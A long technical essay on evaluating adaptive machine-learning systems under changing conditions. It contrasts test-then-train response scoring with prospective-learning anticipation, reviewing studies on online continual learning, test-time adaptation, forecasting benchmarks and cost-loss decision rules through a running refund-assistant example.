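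The refund assistant is in a similar position. When the shop cut its limit, the assistant found out because the payment system rejected a refund. If the shop later restores thirty days, an assistant that refuses every late request will never submit the refund that would have gone through, and it could repeat this mistake for years without any sign of trouble. A tester who only tightens the rules would miss this, so the stream should include changes that loosen them too.

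Later work has removed some of the assumptions. The restarting policy needs V to choose Δ, but nobody knows V in practice. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) shows that a policy can reach the same dependence on V and T without knowing V in advance. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to nonconvex problems, which include training a neural network, by budgeting for changes in the slope of the cost. It still assumes that average variation, V/T, goes to zero.

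A deployed system's regret per step may never fall to zero, because its environment may keep changing at the same rate. Companies, for example, don't revise their terms less and less often as the years go by. If V/T settles at a constant v, dividing the regret formula by T gives a lasting gap of the order of v^(1/3) per step. An environment eight times steadier would only halve that gap. The best interval between restarts also stops growing, so experience from before the last restart is worth little, however much of it there is. Testers therefore can't use "regret falls to zero" as a pass mark. It makes more sense to compare a system with others on the same stream, including very simple ones.

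This is a worst-case bound, however. If the company switched limits after every tenth customer instead of tossing a coin, V would be about twice as large, but an assistant that had learned the pattern could avoid all mistakes. Optimistic online learning, which gives the learner a forecast of the next loss, is designed for streams with patterns like this.

### The case for the standard

Evaluators can apply the response standard without making assumptions about the future. Two people who disagree about whether the company will change its terms again can still agree on how many invalid refunds the assistant approved in March. To estimate prospective risk, which is the expected average loss over future times given the data seen so far, they would first have to agree on how the past relates to the future.

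The standard also reflects what users experience, because every error in the score is an answer that somebody received. Errors just after a change count as much as any others. Preparing for a change improves the score only if the change comes during the test. For example, an assistant that checks the terms on the morning of 1 March gets credit for making no mistakes that day.

Test-then-train scoring depends on the true answers arriving soon. The payment system corrects the assistant in seconds, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, so the lender's response score measures how well the model fitted conditions some time ago.

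These are good reasons to use the standard, but three sets of experiments from 2023 show how a careless version of it can mislead.

### Scoring well by copying recent answers

In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether online accuracy measures adaptation, using two streams of photographs in date order. In the first, the model must identify which of 10,788 landmarks appears in each of about 460,000 pictures. In the second, CLOC, it must assign each of 39 million pictures to one of about 700 places.

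The first test used a "blind" classifier, which predicts the most common label among the last few without using the pictures. On the landmarks, repeating the previous label was right 50% of the time, against 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time, against 2%. Labels presumably repeat because photographers upload several pictures of the same place in a row.

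The researchers then built a neural network, OverAdapt, to exploit the same regularity. Its image encoder was trained on a billion Instagram pictures and stays fixed. Only the final layer trains, using only the most recent pictures. The table compares OverAdapt with two variants in which the whole network trains. Retention is the final model's accuracy on held-out pictures from the entire period.

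| Training pictures | Parts that train | Landmarks: online | Landmarks: retention | CLOC: online | CLOC: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent (OverAdapt) | Final layer | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Most recent | Whole network | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| Random sample of the past | Whole network | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

OverAdapt beat the best existing method on the landmarks by more than 30 points, though the comparison is a little unfair because OverAdapt started with a better encoder. The models in the last two rows of the table started from the same network and differed only in which pictures they trained on. Training on recent pictures more than doubled online accuracy on the landmarks, but the model forgot nearly everything else.

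Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is near-future accuracy, which skips the next S items in the stream and scores the model on the one after. They choose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which was 256 pictures for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC. Both are well under 0.1% of the stream, so conditions should hardly have changed in between. Under this measure, models trained on recent pictures scored about 70% lower on the landmarks than before. Models trained on random samples of the past scored about the same as before and were now well ahead on both streams.

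Hammoud and colleagues call the correlations between neighbouring labels spurious, which is too strong from a user's point of view, since half of the blind classifier's answers on the landmarks were correct. However, the blind classifier needs the true label of the last picture, and a service that already had such labels within seconds would have less need of a classifier. Skipping S items comes closer to a deployment in which true labels arrive late, but it can miss adaptation to brief conditions. If a condition lasts for only 200 pictures and a model adapts to it within 50, the score doesn't reflect this when S is 256, because the condition is over before scoring starts. In a stream with such short episodes, a tester would do better to report online accuracy beside that of the blind classifier than to rely on near-future accuracy alone.

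The shop could run the same check by scoring an assistant that repeats the last correct verdict without reading the message. Refund requests may come in runs, as when a batch of faulty kettles reaches customers in the same week, and this assistant would then do well. Any assistant that adapts should score higher than this baseline.

### Updates that arrive late

Test-then-train scoring pauses the stream while the model trains, but real streams keep running. Ghunaim and colleagues give the example of a filter for harmful posts on Twitter, where users were uploading about 350,000 tweets a minute. If a method takes ten minutes to learn from one minute's tweets, more than three million new ones arrive in the meantime, and an older version of the model has to classify them.

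Their version of the test therefore accounts for computation time. If a learning method takes k times as long as the stream allows, it updates its model only at every k-th step and predicts with the outdated model in between. They compared seven methods on CLOC. Experience replay, which needs the least computation, trains on each new batch together with a small random sample of stored pictures, and they set the speed of the stream so that this method just keeps up. It had the highest online accuracy, 20.3%. RWalk, which needs twice the computation, reached 16.1%, and GSS, which needs about six times as much, reached 9.1%.

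Delay accounts for only part of this. In one control, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed experience replay to match each rival and had it take extra training steps on the batches it did see, and it still performed better. In another, they slowed the stream until every method could keep up and let experience replay use as much computation as its rival. Experience replay then led GSS by 17 points, so the computationally heavier methods were poorly suited to this stream even without a time limit. Many methods in the field came from work on preventing forgetting, which used small datasets with artificial boundaries between tasks.

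These figures also call for caution because they are online accuracies on CLOC, where the blind classifier gets 17%. The two studies differ in their details, but apparently four of the seven methods did worse than copying recent labels and the best did only about three points better. Five of the six researchers behind OverAdapt had also worked on the real-time study, so they were partly criticizing their own measure. The main lesson still holds for near-future accuracy. When Hammoud and colleagues allowed only one update per batch, two of the simplest methods did best on the landmarks, with 29% and 21%. With ten updates per batch, a more elaborate method did best, with 38%.

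*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar time constraint to test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself during use using only unlabeled inputs. It tested methods on ImageNet photographs degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, and restored the original model before each new kind. While a method was still processing earlier images, the latest available model classified the new ones. The table gives average error rates, so lower is better.

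| Method | Stream waits | Stream keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| BN | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |

BN only recomputes the averages the network uses to normalise its signals, which takes almost no extra time. DDA cleans each picture with an image-generating model and is about 810 times slower than the stream, so the unadapted network classifies nearly every picture and the benefit disappears. SAR, from 2023, does better than the older Tent when the stream pauses for adaptation and worse when it doesn't. In a separate test on smaller pictures, RoTTA cut the error rate from 43.5% to 26.5% with no time limit, but with one the error rate rose to 49%, worse than without adaptation.

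These rankings depend on the speed of the stream. When Alfarra and colleagues slowed it to an eighth of its original speed, SAR again outperformed Tent. A system that handles one refund request every ten minutes has plenty of time to learn between customers, so timing it would not change its score. No single speed suits every deployment, so testers should match the stream's speed to the traffic and hardware of the intended one.

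When the corruptions were run one after another without restoring the original model in between, Tent and SHOT performed better with time constraints than without them. Both methods had been overfitting to the early corruptions, and missing some of the updates reduced that overfitting.

### Learning that does worse than starting again

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) studied that problem over much longer streams. They say a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. Tent can collapse because it has no labels, so it adjusts the network to be more confident in its existing predictions. This helps while most of those predictions are correct. But a network that gives the same answer to every picture with complete certainty also satisfies the objective perfectly, and nothing stops the model from drifting towards that state over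 a long stream.

The standard long test ran through the 15 corruptions one after another, using about 750,000 images. Press and colleagues suspected that this was too short and that swings in difficulty between corruptions made the results hard to interpret. Their replacement, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), uses 7.5 million images. Each image has two corruptions, and over the sequence one grows stronger as the other fades. To keep the difficulty steady, they first measured an unadapted network's accuracy on each mixture, which took more than 463 million corrupted images, and then chose a sequence of mixtures on which that accuracy stayed level.

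They also added a baseline, RDumb, which adapts in nearly the same way as an existing method called ETA but resets the network to its original parameters every 1,000 steps. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The middle column shows results on the medium-difficulty version of CCC, and the last column shows the average over five test sets.

| Method | Older test | CCC, medium | Average of five |
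|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 | 19.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 | 25.8 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

ETA looks like one of the best methods available on the older test, but on the longer one it ends up with only 1.1% of its answers right, compared with 38.9% for RDumb. Since RDumb uses essentially the same learning rule, the difference comes almost entirely from resetting. Of the seven methods that carried learned changes forward from batch to batch, only EATA, which penalises large changes to the network's original parameters, stayed above the unadapted model on medium CCC. With a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5%, below both the unadapted model (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%).

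A system that recovers quickly from each change can still degrade over time. ETA adapts quickly and well at first, so it would rank near the top in a test that stopped after the first few changes. The stream has to be long enough for slow damage to show. The tester also has to run a frozen copy of the system on the same stream, because without one they might attribute the decline to harder data.

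RDumb resembles the restarting policy of Besbes, Gur and Zeevi. Their policy discards what the system has learned because the environment has changed, whereas RDumb does so because the learning process itself has gone wrong and the original parameters, though older, are still sound. Both require choosing a restart interval. Press and colleagues chose RDumb's interval using types of corruption that they kept out of the main test.

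*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) addresses this weakness. It points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, that a single interval is unlikely to suit every case, and that the original study covered only artificial corruptions. The paper finds the same long-run problem with other kinds of shift, including artistic renderings of familiar objects. Its own method performs about as well as RDumb with no interval to tune. A smoother accuracy curve is useful because users get worse answers just after a reset. But matching RDumb was still worth reporting three years later, which suggests that resetting is a demanding baseline.

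The response standard also measures little of what a system learns over time, so a system that resets can score high. After seven million pictures, RDumb has retained no more than it had after its first thousand steps. Suppose the shop wipes its assistant's notes every Monday, and the assistant makes three wrong approvals each time before it relearns the fourteen-day limit. It would make 156 mistakes a year, while an assistant with a reliable memory would make three. But if the assistant had written a note to refuse every refund because the payment system broke down for an hour, the wipe would limit the damage to a week. Which assistant scores better depends on how often the notes go wrong, and the shop can test this by running a frozen copy and a weekly-wiped copy on the same stream of customers.

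## Judging adaptation by anticipation of change

An assistant that approves three invalid refunds every March before learning the new limit gets a good response score each year. After two years, though, it has enough evidence to avoid all three mistakes, and under the anticipation standard it should use that evidence before the third March.

The fullest statement of the standard is a theory called prospective learning. *Prospective Learning: Principled Extrapolation to the Future* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) proposed it, and *Prospective Learning: Learning for a Dynamic Future* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) developed the mathematics. The Collective was dissatisfied with existing continual learning methods. If a task alternates between A and B at regular intervals, such a method may eventually learn both tasks, but it still makes some errors after each switch before it adjusts.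 A prospective learner would also learn the schedule and adjust on time.

The Collective tried two standard methods on a task whose two labels swapped meanings every 500 steps. Online gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each example, made many errors at each swap and then slowly improved as it unlearned the old labels. Follow-the-leader, which always uses the predictor with the best record over all past data, learned task A and failed on task B. Neither method uses the fact that the swaps come at regular intervals.

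### An outcome that alternates

De Silva and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which the system receives no informative input and must predict whether the next outcome will be 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. The table compares four ways of predicting the outcome.

| Predictor | Error at odd steps | Error at even steps | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
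| Always predict 0 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Copy the last outcome | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Predict the opposite of the last outcome | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Predict 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Copying fails whenever two neighbouring outcomes differ. At an even step, the last outcome was 0 and the new one is 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Copying is therefore wrong with probability 0.68, and the same is true at odd steps. Copying recent answers did very well on the photo streams in the previous section, where neighbouring labels tended to match, but here it is worse than guessing. Its dynamic regret, measured against the best prediction at each step, stays at 48 errors per hundred steps.

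Predicting the opposite of the last outcome does better because it accounts for the alternation, but a fifth of the outcomes break the pattern, and after each of these the method predicts against the pattern. A predictor that uses the time instead avoids this. Its remaining 20% error comes from randomness in the outcomes, which no predictor can remove.

De Silva and colleagues also tried learners that assumed neither a particular relation between the odd and even probabilities nor a change in the distribution at every step. These learners reached the same 20% but needed more data.

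### Prospective risk and its minimum

The formal version models the data as a stochastic process, a sequence of random draws whose probabilities may change over time and may depend on earlier draws. The draw at time t is Zₜ = (Xₜ, Yₜ), an input with its right answer. A hypothesis is a whole sequence of predictors, one for each time step:

h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, …)

At time t, the learner uses the data so far to choose the entire sequence of predictors, including those for future steps. A time-agnostic hypothesis uses the same predictor at every step, as an ordinary frozen classifier does.

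The future loss of a hypothesis is its average loss over all steps after t:

Lₜ(h) = lim sup (1/τ) × Σ ℓ(s, hₛ(Xₛ), Yₛ)

The sum runs from s = t + 1 to s = t + τ, and τ goes to infinity. ℓ is the loss on a single prediction, between 0 and 1. The "lim sup" covers cases where the average never settles, by taking the highest level to which it keeps returning. Prospective risk is the expected value of this loss, given the data seen so far:

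Rₜ(h) = E[Lₜ(h) | z₁, …, zₜ]

The prospective Bayes risk, Rₜ*, is the lowest risk that any hypothesis chosen using that data can achieve. In the alternating example, it is 0.2.

Under this definition, if a learner chooses its predictors at step 100, the predictor for step 500 cannot use the outcome of step 499. A learner that copied the last outcome it had seen would therefore repeat one value forever, and its prospective risk would be 0.5 rather than 0.68. Prospective risk measures how well a system could predict if it stopped receiving outcomes, which is the main difference from test-then-train scoring, where the system receives every outcome before it predicts the next one.

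Prospective risk averages errors over an infinite future, so the errors in any finite stretch contribute nothing to it. An assistant that will mishandle the next ten Marches and get every later one right has the same prospective risk as one that gets them all right. In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) instead weight future steps so that later steps never count more than earlier ones. In practice, testers can choose a finite horizon and average over that.

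De Silva and colleagues argue for scoring a learner on the future even when today's prediction has no effect on tomorrow's data, a case where minimising current loss might seem sufficient. A learner scored on the whole future has to model every way in which the data varies, since missing even a minor one can lead to large losses later. A learner that only minimises its current loss can do well without representing how the data changes. Prospective risk is therefore a more demanding test, but this argument doesn't show that users would notice the difference where corrections arrive within seconds, as they do for the refund assistant.

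### What the theorem assumes and proves

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the predictor with the lowest average loss on the data so far. De Silva and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if it leaves out time. In their proof, the right label for every input flips at each step. A fixed predictor's error rates at odd and even steps then add up to 100%, so its average error rate is 50%. This is true of every fixed predictor, so more data cannot reveal a better one.

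They also give a milder case with three equally common inputs, where only one input's label alternates between odd and even steps. A fixed predictor must get that input wrong at either odd or even steps, so its error rate averages at least a sixth. Training on past data does better than guessing but never reaches the zero error that a time-dependent predictor could achieve.

The remedy is to search over sequences of predictors instead of single predictors. In its simplest form, prospective empirical risk minimisation chooses the sequence h that minimises

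(1/t) × Σ ℓ(s, hₛ(xₛ), yₛ), summed over s = 1 to t

The predictor for each past step is scored on the data from that step. In the alternating example, the best-scoring sequence predicts 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps, and the learner continues it into the future.

The theorem covers a finite family of possible stochastic processes and has two conditions:

1. The learner searches a class of sequences that grows as data accumulates, and the best sequence in the class gets arbitrarily close to the prospective Bayes risk.
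2. For all sequences in the class at once, loss on past data is a good estimate of loss in the future, and the expected error of that estimate shrinks to zero.

If both hold, prospective empirical risk minimisation is a "strong" learner. For any margin and any level of confidence, there is a time after which its risk stays within that margin of the minimum with that confidence. (The full method guards against averages that fluctuate by taking the worst of several running averages for each sequence.)

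The theorem depends mainly on Condition 2. This condition fails in the earlier case of the two shops with identical records up to 1 March, because keeping the thirty-day limit and switching to fourteen days have the same past loss but different future losses. The theorem covers patterns of change that past data can eventually reveal, such as a limit that drops every March, but it doesn't help with the first unexpected change.

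It also sets no general deadline for learning the pattern. If the cycle's length is known, the problem splits into one ordinary training problem for each position in the cycle, and De Silva and colleagues derive a bound on the required data that grows at most linearly with the length. The bound is very loose. With one example a day and a yearly cycle, its smaller term alone requires 16 × 365 / 0.1² = 584,000 days, or 1,600 years, to guarantee a risk within 0.2 of the best in the class. A learner that assumed most days are alike would need far less data, but yearly patterns are still hard to learn because each date comes only once a year.

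### Experiments on cycles of tasks

De Silva and colleagues implemented the method by giving a neural network the time as an extra input. They converted the time t into 50 numbers, the sines and cosines of πt/i for i from 1 to 25, because future values of a raw step count would all lie outside the range seen in training. Each sine and cosine pair works like a clock hand that goes round once every 2i steps, so the 25 pairs have periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps.

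They tested this on three streams of data.

| Data | Tasks in the cycle | Steps per task | Full cycle | Error by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers | 2, with opposite labels | 20 | 40 steps | 50% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4 | 10 | 40 steps | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 4 | 10 | 40 steps | 74.2% |

In the synthetic stream, the label is the sign of a number in one task and the opposite sign in the other. The image tasks use classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10, and each task numbers its own labels from 1, so a picture of the fourth class should be labelled 4 in the first task and 1 in the second. The four tasks have five, four, four and three labels, so random guessing would be wrong 80%, 75%, 75% and 66.7% of the time on average, or 74.2% overall. Because six of the ten classes change labels during the cycle, even a fixed classifier that recognised the class of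 every picture would get about 35% wrong if the classes are equally common within each task.

The researchers compared the network with follow-the-leader, online gradient descent and Bayesian gradient descent, a continual learning method that doesn't need to know when the task changes. They trained each learner on the data up to some time t, then stopped training and scored it on the rest of the stream, sometimes tens of thousands of steps ahead. They repeated this with five random seeds. On the synthetic stream, the prospective network's error converged to zero. On both image streams, its error fell steeply and approached the minimum, while all three baselines did far worse.

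Part of this result follows from the scoring. Two of the baselines are built to keep learning, but the test stopped their training and used their last predictor for every future task, so they could not score well on labels that flip. Follow-the-leader is a more informative comparison because it trains on all past data, as the prospective network does, and mainly lacks the time input. The gap between the two is therefore good evidence that knowing the time helped.

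The design also helped the network a great deal. The full cycle is 40 steps in all three streams, and one of the 25 clocks has a period of 40 steps. When De Silva and colleagues used the clock periods from the original Transformer network, most of which are much too slow for these streams, the network did poorly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, feeding the time in alongside the image instead of at a later layer raised the error by almost 20 percentage points. So the people who chose the clocks supplied some of the anticipation, as the engineers did when they rewrote the refund assistant's instructions.

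In a harder set of streams, the task varied at random within each block of ten steps, but the blocks alternated between two pairs of tasks on a fixed schedule. The prospective network again approached the minimum risk, and the baselines did not. When the researchers removed the schedule, so that every switch was random with fixed probabilities, the time input gave no advantage. The prospective network and follow-the-leader both reached the minimum risk, which a fixed predictor could also achieve, because the current task is less and less useful for predicting tasks further ahead.

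De Silva and colleagues did not use existing continual learning benchmarks because the tasks in them don't change in a predictable way. This was a sensible choice for testing the theory, but it means all of these experiments show anticipation in environments designed to change predictably. The paper leaves open which real applications would benefit.

### Language models and the alternating sequence

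In an appendix, De Silva and colleagues tested whether language models could continue such sequences. They gave Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models, between 1 and 100 outcomes and had each model write the most likely next 20. For the alternating sequence, the prompt stated that odd and even outcomes had opposite probabilities, so the model only had to work out which was which. They averaged the errors over 100 sequences of each kind.

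Neither model improved as it saw more outcomes. But both also had more than the minimum possible error on a coin with a fixed bias, where there is no change to anticipate. When the researchers asked for ten tosses of a coin that should give 1 three quarters of the time, the models' average probability of writing a 1 was only a half. It looks as though the models couldn't handle random sequences of digits at all, in which case the test is weak evidence about anticipation.

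Larger models did somewhat better. ChatGPT handled the fixed coin correctly, possibly because it wrote out intermediate steps, but still did badly on the changing sequences. GPT-4o would not complete one of them, though it described the right procedure. The researchers did not regard the question as settled, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier. A repeat with current models would have to leave the alternation out of the prompt, since a model that is told the pattern does not need to discover it.

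### Other patterns and less convenient data

Bai, Shuai and colleagues relaxed several of the original conditions and reported results they call preliminary. The 2024 experiments supplied exactly one example at every step. In the follow-up, the number of examples varied at random with an average of one, so about 37% of steps had none. The prospective network still reached a low risk.

They then replaced the cycle with a steady trend, in which the boundary between the two classes moves a little further along a line at every step. Clocks are poorly suited to this because they return to their starting position, which the boundary never does. A network that received powers of the time (t, t², t³ and so on) did best on the trend but poorly on the cycle, where the network with clocks did best. A developer who doesn't know whether the changes will repeat or continue in one direction could supply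 both kinds of input, but the network would then need enough data to learn which kind to rely on.

Another experiment removed the network's access to old data, so that it saw each example once and updated immediately. It then needed nearly ten times as many examples to learn the cycle as the 250 or so it needed when it could train repeatedly on a stored record. This is a substantial drawback for a deployed system, since a full record may be expensive or legally difficult to keep. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that often beats neural networks on tabular data, also worked with the time input and learned faster than the network.

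### Forecasting an event and acting on the forecast

A system can forecast a change correctly and still not be ready for it. When asked, the refund assistant might give a 90% chance that new terms will take effect on 1 March, then approve the kettle refund on 2 March because it wasn't designed to use the forecast in its decisions. Prospective risk would reveal this failure in a classifier, because a classifier's only behaviour is its predictions. For an agent, the tester also has to score the actions.

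Better forecasts don't always lead to better actions, either. Suppose checking the terms costs the shop 1 dollar, a wrong approval costs 30 dollars, and the true chance of a change is 5%. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. An assistant that estimates the chance at 20% correctly checks. One that estimates it at 2% wrongly skips the check, although its estimate is closer to the truth and would score better on average in a forecasting tournament.

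Accurate forecasts may also fail to produce well-timed actions when preparation takes time. Bai, Shuai and colleagues built a small foraging task in which an agent moves along a row of seven cells. Two of the cells alternate in supplying a reward, switching every ten steps, and each reward shrinks after it appears. These two cells are three steps apart, so an agent that waits for the new reward before leaving arrives when much of it is gone. The best policy is to leave while a little reward remains at the old cell, earn nothing on the way, and arrive just as the new reward peaks. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, did not learn this timing. A version trained on prospective risk did better but left a few steps too early, and one that also received the time as an input came close to the optimum.

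*Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents of this kind. An agent sees only the rewards at its own location, so the method trains one model to estimate the rewards it would have found elsewhere and another to estimate longer-term returns. It then compares possible routes, such as the 3⁶ = 729 routes available with three possible moves and a horizon of six steps. The researchers prove that, under conditions similar to those of the earlier theorem, learning from past data eventually leads to the best policy, but they don't yet know how much data this takes. On the foraging task, their agents learned far faster than reinforcement learning agents that also received the time as an input.

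In this test, however, the agent's moves change only its own position, and the rewards follow their schedule whatever it does. The test therefore measures how well the agent plans around a timetable, and provides little evidence about cases where an agent's own actions change the environment. One such case is the bank in *Performative Prediction* whose interest rates cause defaults. Another is the researchers' own motivating example, in which spammers change their habits to get past a filter.

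Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, measured forecasts and actions separately. They had four models search for information before each of the 104 matches, give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and place a virtual 100-dollar bet. They report that the models differed in the quality of their decisions even where their predictions did not. For example, suppose two models both give the favourite a 50% chance and a draw 25%, and the bookmaker pays 1.8 times the stake on the favourite and 4.5 times on a draw. If one model bets 100 dollars on the favourite and the other bets the same on a draw, the first loses 10 dollars on average and the second gains 12.50. Luck has a large influence on winnings over 104 matches, so testers would do better to score each bet by its expected value than by its actual payout.

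### What forecasting benchmarks show about anticipation

Forecasting benchmarks for language models use questions about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which takes some of its questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket and generates others from databases, for instance of economic statistics. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench compares the models' probabilities with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

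The models have improved quickly at forecasting. When Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and Metaculus projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

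Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity, arguing that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from a single exercise in 2024, so comparing them with newer models depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, but it reports that the Institute acknowledges this weakness in the comparison. The questions' time horizons matter more for the study of anticipation than who is ahead. When Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* appeared, only a fraction of the questions had resolved, and most of those had the shortest horizons, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can prepare for changes a year away.

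Another problem with market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast by other people. Dominus (2026) calculated that, of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the price. After he allowed for the number of comparisons, none was clearly better than repeating the price. This is a baseline like the blind classifier, and a benchmark should report its score too. Dataset questions don't come with a price, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

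Some of the skill these benchmarks reward is closer to quick response than to anticipation. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, describes how the firm's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans for another. This work is useful, and people do it too, but a system that finds published information sooner than its rivals can score well without having learned how the world tends to change.

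Benchmark questions also specify which event to predict and by what date, whereas the refund assistant would have to realise for itself that its terms might change in March. Most benchmark questions are unconditional, while an agent choosing what to do needs to know what will follow from each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the models of the time on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions, but a proper benchmark was still months away.

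A more direct test would give an assistant a history and watch what it does without asking for a forecast. One copy could work through two simulated years in which the shop changes its refund terms every 1 March, and another through two years with the same number of changes on random dates. In the third year, the tester would change the terms on 1 March for both and score only the first customer of the day, before any rejected payment could reveal the change. If the first copy does better, it has learned the schedule. The tester would also have to count how often each copy checks the terms, because an assistant that checks before every answer would pass on 1 March without anticipating the change.

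## When each standard is the right one

A tester can check most of the premises behind the two standards before choosing between them. Judging a system by its response makes sense if the system soon finds out that it was wrong, if conditions last longer than it takes to learn them, and if the mistakes in the meantime are tolerable. Three wrong refunds may be acceptable if the system learns a limit that will apply to the next hundred customers, but not if the limit changes again after the fourth refund.

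The anticipation standard requires more of the environment. A tester can fairly demand that a model anticipate a change only when past data help predict it, preparing for it takes time, and a false alarm does less harm than a late response.

### The conditions for demanding anticipation

The bacterium *E. coli* lives in surroundings that meet all three conditions. *Biological Prescience* (Deans, 2021), a review of anticipation in living things, describes how the bacterium passes from soil into a host's mouth, where the temperature rises, and then into the intestines, where oxygen runs out. Switching to a metabolism that works without oxygen takes time and energy, and bad timing can kill the cell. In experiments Deans reviews, warmth alone made the bacteria turn down the genes for using oxygen and turn up those for living without it, while oxygen was still plentiful.

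Reacting would work as well as forecasting if the switch were instant. If the refund assistant can read the current terms instantly and without using extra resources, it gains nothing by forecasting them. If warmth did not help the bacteria predict oxygen levels, they would be like the two shops with identical records up to 1 March, where no amount of past data helps.

The condition about false alarms needs to account for their frequency as well as their cost. The shop's 1-in-30 threshold for checking its terms comes from the cost-loss rule in *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned weather forecasts. If preparing for an event costs C and being unprepared for it costs L, a user should prepare whenever the event's probability is greater than C/L. No forecast can therefore justify preparing when C exceeds L, but even a warning that is usually wrong is worth acting on when C is much smaller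 than L.

Hospitals face this trade-off with models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of alerts were correct at the chosen threshold. By the cost-loss rule, answering every alert is worthwhile only if answering one costs less than 14.5% of the loss that a true alert prevents.

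A tester can turn the rule into a score called relative economic value:

V = (E_base − E) / (E_base − E_perfect)

E is the expense of acting on the system's forecasts, E_perfect is the expense with perfect forecasts, and E_base is the expense of the best policy that knows only how often the event occurs. Suppose the shop's terms change on 5 of 100 mornings, each check costs 1 dollar, and each missed change costs 30 dollars. Without forecasts, the cheapest policy is to check every morning, for 100 dollars. With perfect forecasts, checking only on the 5 mornings when terms change would cost 5 dollars. An assistant that checks on 12 mornings and catches four of the five changes costs 12 + 30 = 42 dollars, so its value is (100 − 42)/(100 − 5), or 0.61. If a missed change costs 100 dollars instead, the same behaviour costs 112 dollars, more than checking every morning, and its value is −0.13.

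*MW-Nowcast* (2026), which forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, calculates this value over a range of cost-loss ratios. For each ratio, it reports the best result across all attainable probability thresholds for acting. That is reasonable when people will decide for themselves how to use the forecast. But an assistant acts on its own forecasts, so a tester should score the checks it actually made.

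### How quickly foresight fades

The information in past data often runs out as the horizon lengthens. De Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a process that has two states, 0 and 1, and stays in its current state with a probability of only 0.1 at each step. Take the probability that the process will be in its present state k steps from now, and subtract the probability that it will be in the other one. After one step the difference is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and each further step multiplies it by −0.8. The best forecast is therefore the opposite state when k is odd and the same state when k is even, and its error is

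0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8^k

| Steps ahead | Lowest possible error | Cost-loss ratios at which the forecast affects the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.45 to 0.55 |

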